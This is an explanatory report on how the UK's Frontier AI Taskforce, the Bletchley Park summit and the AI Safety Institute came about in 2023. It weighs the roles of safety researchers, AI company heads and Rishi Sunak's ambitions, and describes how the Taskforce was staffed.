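# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley summit as a model of how the AI safety community can influence governments

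## What did the British government do about frontier AI in 2023?

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a British government team set up to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. It began as a £100 million programme that Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, funded in April 2023. That November it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which ministers described as the world's first of its kind. Sunak also brought governments, company heads and researchers together on 1 and 2 November for a summit at Bletchley Park, the estate where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration there, a statement on AI risk that mentioned catastrophic harm.

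In March 2023 the British government published a plan for AI that mentioned existential risk only in passing and proposed no new law for the time being. Within months, ministers took up the dangers of advanced AI, and many people who had warned about these dangers for years concluded that they could influence other governments too.

### The terms

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that equal or surpass the best models of the day. In late 2023 this mostly meant large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text and which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Because the definition depends on the best models at the time, a frontier model may be well behind the frontier a year later. The definition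 excludes narrow AI, meaning systems for a single task, but the organisers included a few potentially dangerous narrow systems in the summit's scope.

The government's definition of frontier AI compares a model with its rivals and does not require it to be dangerous. A competing definition came from a July 2023 paper by researchers at AI developers, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft, and at policy organisations. It reserved the term for models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, so applying it requires a judgement about a model's possible harms. According to Bristows' *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, a law firm's briefing, much of the summit's focus came from this paper.

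Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. An engineered epidemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential. The summit's organisers concentrated on deliberate misuse of AI, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. They left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international forums and to domestic policy. Experts disagreed about how serious the dangers were, and *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, acknowledged that some considered the risks overstated.

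"AI safety" has no agreed definition. The summit's organisers used it to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI of every kind, whether physical, psychological or economic. WFD's *The increasing impact of AI* also gives a much narrower definition from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which describes AI safety as a branch of machine learning research that looks for the causes of unintended behaviour and builds tools to make systems reliable. The "AI safety community" consists of the researchers, non-profits, funders and writers who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including the American non-profits the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research.

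Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and its donors have paid for much of the work on AI risk. It overlaps with the AI safety community, but many effective altruists give their money to global health, and many researchers who fear advanced AI have no connection with the movement. The safety community is harder to separate from industry, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic employ people who work on preventing catastrophe and also sell the technology.

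An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, including dangerous things, and of how well its safeguards hold. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), officials set out what they wanted to measure:

- abilities that would make it easier for an attacker to cause real harm;
- effects on society, such as manipulation or biased outputs;
- the strength of a system's safeguards and cybersecurity;
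- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or copying itself.

They warned that such tests may miss the limits of a model's abilities and said they would not certify any system as safe. To test a model before its public release, an outside body needs the developer's permission to examine it (called pre-deployment access), people who know how to run the tests, and computers to run them on. A government that has these things itself, along with the money and authority to use them, has what political scientists call state capacity.

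### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, presented *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament. This white paper, a government policy document of a kind that often precedes legislation, proposed five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning people should be able to challenge a harmful decision. Existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, would apply the principles in their own fields, at first without any new legal force. The government expected to give regulators a statutory duty to "have due regard" to the principles when Parliament had time, but would drop the idea if the voluntary arrangement worked.

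The reasoning was economic, since ministers feared that rigid requirements would hold back innovation. They preferred to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They did plan a central team to watch for risks that no single regulator covered. The team would also monitor improbable but severe risks, such as biosecurity threats and existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across most tasks). The government had therefore recognised existential risk from AI by March, but had not built a policy on it. It also thought it was too soon to decide who should be liable for harm from foundation models, the broadly trained systems from which most frontier AI comes.

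On 24 April, ministers announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, a body they had first mentioned in March in an update of Britain's foreign and security strategy. Its original purpose was much broader than safety. In that day's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the UK government said the Taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on procurement for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The government wanted Britain to have its own "sovereign" capabilities and businesses to adopt the technology widely. Donelan called safety and reliability the greatest capability the country could develop, but mainly because the public would not otherwise trust AI enough to use it.

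Over the next two months the emphasis changed. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). On 7 June, while visiting Washington for talks with President Biden, he announced that Britain would host a world summit on AI safety that autumn. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* linked the announcement to a warning the week before, in which dozens of leading experts had compared the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons.

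On 18 June, Sunak's government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, as chair of the Taskforce. In the announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers now listed safety research before the summit as a key focus for the coming months. They also reported that AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models.

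Ministers chose Bletchley Park as the venue in August and published five objectives for the summit on 4 September. Three days later they renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth attributed the new name to the growing risks that more capable systems could bring to cybersecurity and biosecurity. He said the mission was to build a research team inside government that could evaluate those risks, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, still lists parts of the April agenda among the Taskforce's tasks, including strengthening British AI capability and finding uses for frontier models in public services.

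Sunak made his fullest case for the policy on 26 October, in a speech at the Royal Society in London (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most extreme and unlikely cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted the experts' statement on extinction, then said that people need not lose sleep over the risk and that some specialists thought it would never happen. He also announced the AI Safety Institute.

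The summit opened six days later, on 1 November. The participating countries agreed the Declaration that day, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On 2 November, the government confirmed in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the Taskforce would become the Institute and that Hogarth would stay as chair. The launch came 31 weeks after the white paper. The Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

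### Who held power

The executive, and in particular the prime minister, made most of the decisions. Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and to the technology secretary, a post that Donelan held for most of the year and Chloe Smith held in May and June. Ministers modelled his role on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, whose chair had authority to make decisions quickly. Matt Clifford, the chair of a government research funding agency, advised Sunak and the technology secretary on setting up the Taskforce. He and Jonathan Black then served as the prime minister's representatives for the summit and negotiated with countries and companies beforehand.

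The Taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had roughly 1,500 civil servants. It followed the usual rules for public spending, though Hogarth often called it a start-up inside government. DSIT's most senior official was responsible for the Taskforce's spending, the Treasury controlled that spending as it did any other, and the department's ministers were accountable to Parliament. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

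Parliament received the white paper and a series of ministerial statements, but it passed no law on frontier AI in 2023, and Sunak did not ask for one. He told the Royal Society that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", since nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. According to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*, he accepted after the summit that "binding requirements" would probably become necessary, but he wanted to move quickly without them for now.

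This choice left much of the power with the companies. At Bletchley they agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records their commitments to let the Institute test models before release. But the agreement was voluntary, and the UK government said that the Institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. If an evaluation found something alarming, officials could tell the developer and ministers, but they had no new legal power to keep the model off the market.

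### Four claims in one phrase

Calling these events "a model of influence" implies that the AI safety community caused the change, that the change was substantive, that others could repeat it, and that it lasted. These four claims need different evidence, and any one of them could be false while others are true. For instance, a government might build a serious testing body for reasons unrelated to the safety community.

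The timing partly supports the causal claim. Dragos Tudorache, who was steering the European Union's AI law through the European Parliament, said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) that Sunak began to warn about AI in earnest only after an open letter on AI risk in March. But that spring ChatGPT had also made AI a public subject, and the prime minister was listening to the heads of the leading companies. Critics in the same report thought Sunak wanted to court technology firms and regain some standing for Britain after Brexit. Joe White, the British technology envoy to the United States, gave a more practical reason for the focus on existential risk, which was that other forums such as the G7 were already handling other issues.

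Stronger evidence that the AI safety community influenced the government would be a memo, meeting or adviser's recommendation linking a particular proposal to a particular decision, with officials confirming that it changed their minds. Evidence that ministers had already chosen the same course for commercial or diplomatic reasons would count against the claim. A more modest claim is that ministers wanted a taskforce anyway and the community shaped what it worked on. Any such influence would show in the taskforce's move from public-service pilots in April to frontier risk in September.

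The change had substance if it let the government do things it could not do before. Signs of this would include researchers on the payroll, completed tests of unreleased models, and developers altering a model because of the results. The case would be weaker if companies withheld access or the tests made no difference to any decision. The announced £100 million is weak evidence by itself, because ministers had first promised it for a wider set of purposes. The Declaration should also be judged more by what the signatories did afterwards than by their signatures. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, one reader gave the wording "maybe B+" and hoped for later agreements "with teeth".

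The United States and Singapore had both agreed to work with the British institute by the day of its launch. New institutes in other countries would show that the policy spread, but not whether the method of influence did, because a government can copy an institution without any pressure from a safety community. Better evidence that the method can be repeated would be a case in which similar people used similar means in a different political system and got a comparable result. Success that depended on local advantages would be evidence against this. In June 2023, the UK government pointed to some such advantages, crediting Britain's departure from the European Union with letting it act faster and drawing attention to the AI companies with offices in London.

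In 2023, no one could yet test whether the influence would last. Ministers said that the Institute put the Taskforce on a permanent footing, and Sunak promised to invest in AI safety for the rest of the decade, but he had to hold an election by January 2025 and no statute bound his successor. It would be evidence of lasting influence if a later government, ideally of another party, kept up the funding, the expert staff, the access to models and the attention to catastrophic risk, or put the arrangements into law. Budget cuts, the loss of access or a move to other priorities would be evidence against it. A change of name would be weak evidence unless the budget or the choice of research also changed.

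## What persuaded ministers to put catastrophic risk at the centre?

In the first half of 2023, Sunak and his advisers heard about the dangers of advanced AI from the heads of AI companies, one of the field's most famous scientists, and a Downing Street adviser who was already worried about them. The conversations with the companies are the best documented. Researchers and non-profits outside industry had laid the groundwork over several years, but there is much less evidence that they changed a particular decision.

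### Groundwork before 2023

British ministers had an official position on uncontrolled AI eighteen months before the white paper. In the *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, they said they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want. They told the Office for AI, a small policy unit, to coordinate the assessment of long-term risks across government and to evaluate how much technical expertise officials had. The passage comes near the end of a document of more than sixty pages, after sections on data, computing power, finance, trade and the use of AI in public services.

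Three British groups had advised officials on catastrophic risks for years: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University; the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford University and works on how governments and companies should manage advanced AI; and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that covers extreme risks, including pandemics as well as AI. The 2021 strategy's language on these risks is close to theirs, and they probably had some influence on it, given their contact with officials. But similar wording does not show who drafted it, and the government set up nothing on the scale of the Taskforce in the eighteen months that followed.

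Few politicians had grasped the subject. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a long article that relies heavily on unnamed officials, recounts a 2021 meeting between a group of MPs and James Phillips, a neuroscientist who had joined Downing Street the year before. Phillips wanted to warn them that AI models could reflect somebody else's politics, and one of the questions he got was "What's AI?" As late as March 2023, the white paper listed existential risk only among improbable dangers for officials to monitor. The early advisory work may have mattered more later, because when ministers wanted to act on frontier AI, Britain already had people who had thought about how to do it.

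### What Sunak heard in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, in March 2023. Sunak later told Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, while the telephone had taken fifty years.

According to Dunn, Henry de Zoete brought AI companies' warnings into Downing Street. De Zoete had worked on the campaign to leave the European Union and, in Silicon Valley, with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. After arriving in Downing Street in 2022, he told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, about a White House visit at which executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that they did not fully understand what their models were doing or what risk they might pose. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023, Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing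 AI imitation of his own voice.

In this case a named adviser gave Sunak a specific warning, which is better evidence of influence than a list of people who were in government at the time. Dunn does not date the briefing precisely enough to show whether it came before the white paper. If it did, it had little effect on that document.

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, also spoke to the government. He told Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) carried huge risks. Officials had been imagining chatbots that launched nuclear weapons. Hinton thought this was possible, but he worried more about persuasion. According to someone at the meeting, he reminded Burghart that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the US Capitol just by tweeting, and asked what a superintelligence could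 get people to do. The Bletchley summit's organisers later left misinformation to other forums, so the government did not simply adopt Hinton's priorities.

In the first open letter, published in late March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, and Elon Musk both signed it. The letter and the white paper became news in the same week, and Politico's headline on 29 March was "UK goes light-touch on AI as Elon Musk sounds the alarm". British ministers did not take up the pause. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, declined to sign. Hassabis objected that a pause would work only if the whole world joined, including China, and that nobody could monitor it. He also feared that chips would keep improving in the meantime,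 so many more people could build dangerous systems when the pause ended.

Ian Hogarth published his essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the Financial Times in mid-April 2023. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes his warning that God-like AI could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Hogarth urged companies to cooperate instead of racing, accept some government oversight and spend more on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Near the end he wrote about his sister Rosemary, a doctor who was diagnosed with an aggressive brain tumour in 2012, kept working and died in 2015. He said he understood why people wanted to believe that a superhuman intelligence would solve such problems. An Effective Altruism Forum member who shared the essay in *FT: We must slow down the race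 to God-like AI* thought Hogarth had got a lot right.

The essay made Hogarth a public voice on AI risk two months before Sunak's government appointed him. About ten days after it appeared, ministers announced the Taskforce's £100 million and still described a programme of infrastructure and public services, so the essay had not settled the Taskforce's purpose. If the essay influenced anything, it was probably the choice of Hogarth as chair and, through him, the Taskforce's later direction.

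On 24 May, after Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street, the UK government published a joint statement saying they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The company heads agreed to work closely with the Taskforce. Much of the statement concerns public services and economic benefits. It includes existential threats among the risks the group discussed and does not quote Sunak.

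TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, based partly on two people with knowledge of the meeting. After a polite conversation about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit in November and persuaded each to let the Taskforce test new models before release.

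Part of this account does not fit the dates. The Center for AI Safety published that declaration on 30 May, six days after the meeting, and Sunak cannot have meant the March letter, because none of the three had signed it. Perhaps they had already signed the declaration and Sunak knew about it, or the sources merged two conversations. The promise of access is easier to confirm, since Sunak announced it in a speech about three weeks later. If he did mention a summit at the 24 May meeting, the declaration cannot have given him the idea, although his government cited it when announcing the summit on 7 June.

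Hassabis may have given Sunak the idea of an international discussion of AI safety that included China. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, told Goldsmith in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* that Hassabis suggested it to Sunak after ChatGPT came out. Sunak later held such a discussion and invited China. Mallaby heard this from the prime minister's advisers. Hassabis never mentioned it to him, so he was evidently not claiming the credit. This is the closest match between a proposal and a decision in any of the reported conversations, but it depends on what advisers remembered some time afterwards, and other people may have made the same suggestion.

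### Four explanations

People have offered four explanations for the change, and more than one may be true. They lead to different predictions about when ministers would have changed course and what they would have done next.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected content |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy by the safety community | Ministers act soon after meeting safety researchers or reading their proposals | Policy follows the community's own ideas, such as tests for dangerous abilities |
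| Lobbying by AI companies | Ministers act soon after company heads brief them | Policy spares the leading companies, or burdens their smaller rivals more |
| Sunak's search for a British role and a legacy | Sunak takes the initiative and wants results before an election | Policy favours visible international projects in which Britain can come first |
| A general alarm | Many governments change course together after ChatGPT and the open letters | Governments adopt similar priorities |

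### Advocacy by the safety community

This explanation accounts for the policy's content better than its timing. By September the Taskforce was concentrating on risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity, which safety researchers had worked on for years, and Bengio sat on its advisory board. But the March letter and Hogarth's essay had little influence on the plans ministers announced in April, and most of the community's visible involvement came after Sunak had decided to act.

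In September 2023 Politico published an investigation into the effective altruist ties of the people and organisations around Sunak's AI policy. People close to the Taskforce reportedly dismissed it, and one source told Titcomb (2023) that the inside joke about effective altruists was that they were "not effective or altruists". Titcomb's Telegraph article, *‘This is his climate change’*, published later that month, described further links. Three of the six outside research organisations working with the Taskforce had been awarded grants by FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading donor to effective altruist causes. The Alignment Research Center had returned its money, Redwood Research had never received any, and the Collective Intelligence Project was unsure whether it could spend its grant.

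A shared funder shows that people moved in the same circles, but the Taskforce took on these partners after Sunak had announced the summit, so they cannot explain that decision. An unnamed AI researcher told Titcomb that the links existed because only effective altruists had been thinking about the subject until 2023. That is an exaggeration, since Hassabis had founded DeepMind in 2010 with safety in mind, after he and a co-founder bonded at a lecture on the subject. Still, a government that suddenly wanted specialists in catastrophic AI risk would have found many of them in or near effective altruism, whoever had first alarmed it.

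The evidence therefore suggests that the safety community played a smaller role than its admirers or Politico's readers might think. It had kept catastrophic risk under discussion before 2023, and it supplied people and methods once ministers asked for them. It also organised the declaration of 30 May, which gave Sunak a respectable public reason for a summit he may already have been considering.

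### Lobbying by AI companies

The companies had the best access. Altman had met Sunak months before the May meeting, and the government had heard the OpenAI and Anthropic briefing that de Zoete arranged, so Sunak's unexpected question in the cabinet room is weak evidence that he had come to the subject independently. Hassabis's reported proposal also points to company influence. But he fits two of the explanations, because he had worried about AI safety for more than a decade and also ran one of the firms that stood to gain or lose.

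*Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, reported further ties through Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, who was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, a firm that backs company founders. Entrepreneur First had raised £130 million in 2022 from investors who included Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, and both men had also invested in 2017. Clifford therefore had a business relationship with people whose companies the summit would discuss, but the investments do not show that he changed the agenda for them.

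Some critics expected the policy to end in rules that only large companies could afford. One lobbyist told Titcomb that the obsession with existential risk could concentrate power in OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and called it "regulatory capture happening in real time", meaning that an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to supervise it. The danger would have been greatest if Britain had required licences for powerful models, which established firms could have obtained more easily than newcomers, but it introduced none in 2023.

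Other critics complained that talk of extinction distracted from AI's current effects on people's lives. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge wanted better public understanding of AI, stronger regulators and laws suited to the new problems, and pointed out that none of these was on the summit's agenda. AlgorithmWatch later made a similar complaint in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously, but argues that effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and ideology. If wealthy technologists pay for research on the dangers that interest them, ministers will hear more about those dangers than about others, even if everyone involved is sincere.

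Defenders of the policy reply that scientists outside industry gave the same warning. Bengio was a university professor, and Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Both signed the statement on extinction risk, along with some 350 others. Their signatures make it hard to dismiss the risk as an invention of marketing departments. But they do not show whose advice Sunak followed, and it was the company heads whom he invited to Downing Street on 24 May.

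The industry was also divided. Meta's leaders did not sign the declaration. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained about the government's focus on safety, saying "You're putting people off AI". Mallaby made a related point about investors such as Marc Andreessen, who had good reason to oppose new rules. They back start-ups likely to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which governments can hardly control. If there was capture, it was by a few leading developers against the wishes of other powerful firms.

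It is also unclear why companies that wanted to avoid regulation would have frightened a government whose white paper had just promised them very little of it. The alarm put that promise at risk and led officials to make at least one demand that the companies refused outright. The officials wanted the weights of the companies' models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and amount to the product itself. Goldsmith, a law professor, suspected that companies asked for regulation so that they could say they had done so if something later went wrong. Mallaby thought Altman was probably insincere and Amodei was the most likely to choose safety under pressure. Mallaby also cited Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI policy in President Biden's White House and remembered the companies telling him that the technology was frightening and that he needed to act.

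There is good evidence that company heads helped put catastrophic risk on Sunak's agenda, but much less that they did so cynically.

### A British role and a legacy for Sunak

At the start of 2023 Sunak made five promises to voters, on inflation, growth, the health service, public debt and migrants crossing the Channel in small boats, but none on AI. *After the AI summit, Rishi Sunak has a potential legacy to cite* (2023) describes AI safety as the dignified mission that might save him from being remembered as a footnote to his more dramatic predecessors, Boris Johnson and Liz Truss. A former government adviser told Titcomb that Sunak had "zeroed in on it as his legacy moment" and called it "his climate change".

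Britain also needed a role in AI, and in May 2023 the *New Statesman* (2023) reported concern that it was falling behind the European Union and the United States. The government hoped that tight European rules would drive AI businesses to Britain, but the European market was so large that companies might find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere, which would cancel the British advantage. Dunn argues that Sunak could do little more than bring others together to talk, because Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and Britain had no leading model of its own. Shabbir Merali, who had worked on AI strategy at the Foreign Office, was more hopeful, calling AI safety "a thing that the UK can actually lead on".

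Britain's search for a leading role explains well why the government held a world summit within a year, set up a first-of-its-kind institute and passed no legislation. But the Institute for Government warned that light regulation at home could leave Britain with little say if Brussels and Washington agreed on strict rules together. A prime minister who mainly wanted binding international regulation would have had good reason to start with his own country.

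Sunak could have sought a legacy in AI for hospitals or schools, so ambition does not explain why he chose catastrophic risk. In his October speech at the Royal Society, he said that a speech about AI's opportunities would have been easier to give, and was the one he really wanted to give. One explanation, offered by Merali, is that existential risk is where a country most needs abilities of its own. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill credited the prime minister with attempting global leadership in an important field, while acknowledging complaints about the summit's narrow guest list and gloomy agenda.

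A less flattering theory appeared a week before the summit. The New European's *Here's why Rishi Sunak is really talking about the dangers of AI* compared him with an executive who expects redundancy and presents himself as an expert in a field with well-paid jobs. Sunak did later take such jobs. He advises Microsoft, and *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025), from ACOBA, the committee that advised on former ministers' employment, concerns a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. These appointments make the charge of capture harder to dismiss, but they came about two years after the decisions of 2023 and are weak evidence of his motives then, because an AI company would have wanted a former prime minister with a sincere interest in the subject just as much.

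Sunak's own recollections are consistent with AI having been a personal project. He told Elliott that a prime minister can push only a handful of priorities through the system and that AI should be one of them. He regretted not talking more to the country about the coming change and what it would mean for families and public services.

### A general alarm

Observers at the time often gave the simplest explanation, that the warnings had alarmed Sunak. A post on Inforrm, a media law blog, suggested that claims of an existential threat had "jolted" him into action despite his reputation as a friend of technology. Ropes & Gray's *Is the UK's approach to AI regulation evolving*, a law firm's commentary on the declaration of 30 May, cited reports that he was increasingly worried, and noted that some observers found the fears unrealistic. Other governments heard the same warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic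 had taken theirs to the White House before they brought it to London, and by late May the G7 countries had agreed that AI safety would need international effort.

The alarm helps explain why Sunak was willing to listen and why other leaders accepted his invitation. But it did not give every government the same priorities. The European Union continued with a law that would require organisations to assess the risks of certain uses of AI, keep records and give the authorities access to some internal data. Coulter (2023) reported on 22 September, in *EU considering whether to attend Britain's AI summit, spokesperson says*, that the EU had not yet decided whether to send officials. The United States set up its own AI safety institute at about the same time as Britain, but with roughly a tenth of the budget, according to TIME.

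Two weeks before the summit, Sunak was still trying to persuade other governments. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported on 19 October that he wanted governments at Bletchley Park to agree that AI could do "catastrophic harm". This suggests that ChatGPT and the open letters had not persuaded them all to the same degree.

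## How was the Taskforce built, and who worked in it?

When Sunak announced a world summit on AI safety in June 2023, the government had little ability to test a frontier model. The science and technology department, DSIT, employed only one researcher in the field, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted his PhD in April to join it. Hogarth had less than twenty weeks between his appointment and the summit to build a team. Ministers looked to the team that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines as a model for how to do it.

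### A design borrowed from the pandemic

Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, chaired the Vaccine Taskforce from May 2020 and later gave a lecture on its lessons, *From Wartime to Peacetime*. Introducing the text on the website ConservativeHome, Paul Goodman wrote that many people would call the taskforce the government's biggest success.

According to the UK Vaccine Taskforce's own 2020 account, Bingham reported directly to the prime minister while working within the business department. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that she had made a direct line to him a condition of taking the job. The business and health departments were at odds, and she expected ministers and officials to interfere if she lacked his authority. She set the strategy and chose a team that could negotiate directly with manufacturers. According to Diplomat Magazine's *Westminster Reflections*, outside experts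 assessed the vaccines, while civil servants under Nick Elliott, a Ministry of Defence official, managed the projects and kept them within the rules.

Bingham had less freedom over money. In her statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, she said that a committee of ministers made the large spending decisions and departmental officials made the smaller ones. The threshold was £150 million, according to Research Professional News' *Government had to change rules and establish ministerial panel*.

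Sunak gave Hogarth a similar position, except that Hogarth reported to the technology secretary as well as to the prime minister. The government promised him the same "delegated authority" but did not say how much he could spend without a minister's approval. Ollie Ilott became the Taskforce's director and led its civil servants, much as Elliott had done for Bingham. Ilott had previously run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team and then Sunak's domestic private office.

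A career official usually runs an ordinary civil service unit and reports to ministers through several layers of management. Staff often move to unrelated posts after a few years. Bingham complained to the inquiry that this rotation and the use of management consultancies kept the government from building its own expertise. Hogarth could go straight to the prime minister and hire outside specialists for one technical job, though they still worked under DSIT's rules.

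The two taskforces differed greatly in scale. By December 2020 the government had signed vaccine contracts with an expected cost of £2.9 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). That was 29 times the AI team's initial budget, which would have fallen entirely below the £150 million line. Bingham also had a clearer goal, because clinical trials could establish whether a vaccine worked, while in 2023 there was no agreed test for whether a frontier model was safe. Hogarth's team therefore had to invent much of what it needed, and it depended on the companies it was assessing for access to their models.

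### Hiring without company salaries

Hogarth measured his progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI; Rajkumar, for example, had three. In the first progress report, which the UK government published on 7 September, Hogarth wrote that after 11 weeks the team had a total of more than 50 years of experience. In the second, on 30 October, he wrote that after 18 weeks it had 150.

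These figures show that a government with almost no specialists could find some quickly, but not how many it found, since five researchers with ten years of experience each give the same total as ten with five. In February 2024, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported 23 technical researchers with a combined 168 years of experience, or about seven years each. If the average was similar in October, the 150 years belonged to roughly twenty people.

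The totals also don't show how much time each person gave to the Taskforce. Yarin Gal, the research director, remained an associate professor at Oxford. Hogarth did not define frontier experience, so it might have meant training large models at a company or studying much smaller ones at a university. The totals also didn't measure whether the team had finished any tests.

Growth slowed after the summit. The team's combined experience grew by about 100 years in the seven weeks between the first two reports, but by only 18 years between November and January. Some people who had helped in the early months were leaving by then.

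Hogarth called hiring the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced. Pay for machine learning researchers had risen sharply, and the leading companies also offered prestige and a chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission", he wrote. He offered researchers a place in what he called the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate frontier models, and told them the months before the summit were a critical time to influence AI safety. He also wanted to give them the same resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, including computing power and deep access to models. Academics could keep their university posts, and some staff came on loan from partner organisations.

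People outside the Taskforce helped Hogarth recruit. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, he wrote that AI researchers there had been telling their contacts to join and had used up goodwill with company leaders to promote the Taskforce. This is one of the clearest signs of practical help from a network of people worried about AI, though it came after Sunak had set the policy. Hiring by appeal to mission probably also favoured the safety community, whether or not Hogarth did, because such appeals work best on people who already think advanced AI is dangerous.

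The appeal could attract senior people. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth that he might never hire someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Seven months later Hogarth announced that Irving was joining as a research director.

### The safety community's share

Hogarth named seven advisory board members, four senior researchers and eleven partner organisations in the two progress reports. The table sorts them by their main background.

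| | Safety community | National security | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center | Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency; Matt Collins, deputy national security adviser; Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security | Yoshua Bengio; Matt Clifford; Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
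| Senior researchers | David Krueger, Cambridge; Jade Leung, from OpenAI | None | Yarin Gal, Oxford; Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence |
| Partners | ARC Evals; Redwood Research; Center for AI Safety; Apollo Research | None | RAND; Trail of Bits; Collective Intelligence Project; Advai; Faculty; Gryphon Scientific; OpenMined |

By this count, the safety community supplied 7 of the 22 names, or about a third. Some of the classifications are debatable. Bengio made his reputation in academic machine learning but had become one of the best-known people speaking about extinction risk, and the Collective Intelligence Project had won a grant from FTX. Counting both as part of the safety community would raise its share to about two-fifths. Leung could equally count as a company recruit, since she had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence.

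The AI safety community was more prominent in the research than on the board. In September it accounted for four of the eight senior researchers and partners. By the end of October its share had fallen to six of fifteen, because most of the new partners were specialists from other fields.

Counting names gives a small charity the same weight as a large contractor and leaves out junior staff. Hogarth wrote in September that his team included people from Microsoft, DeepMind and three safety organisations: the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He did not say how many came from each.

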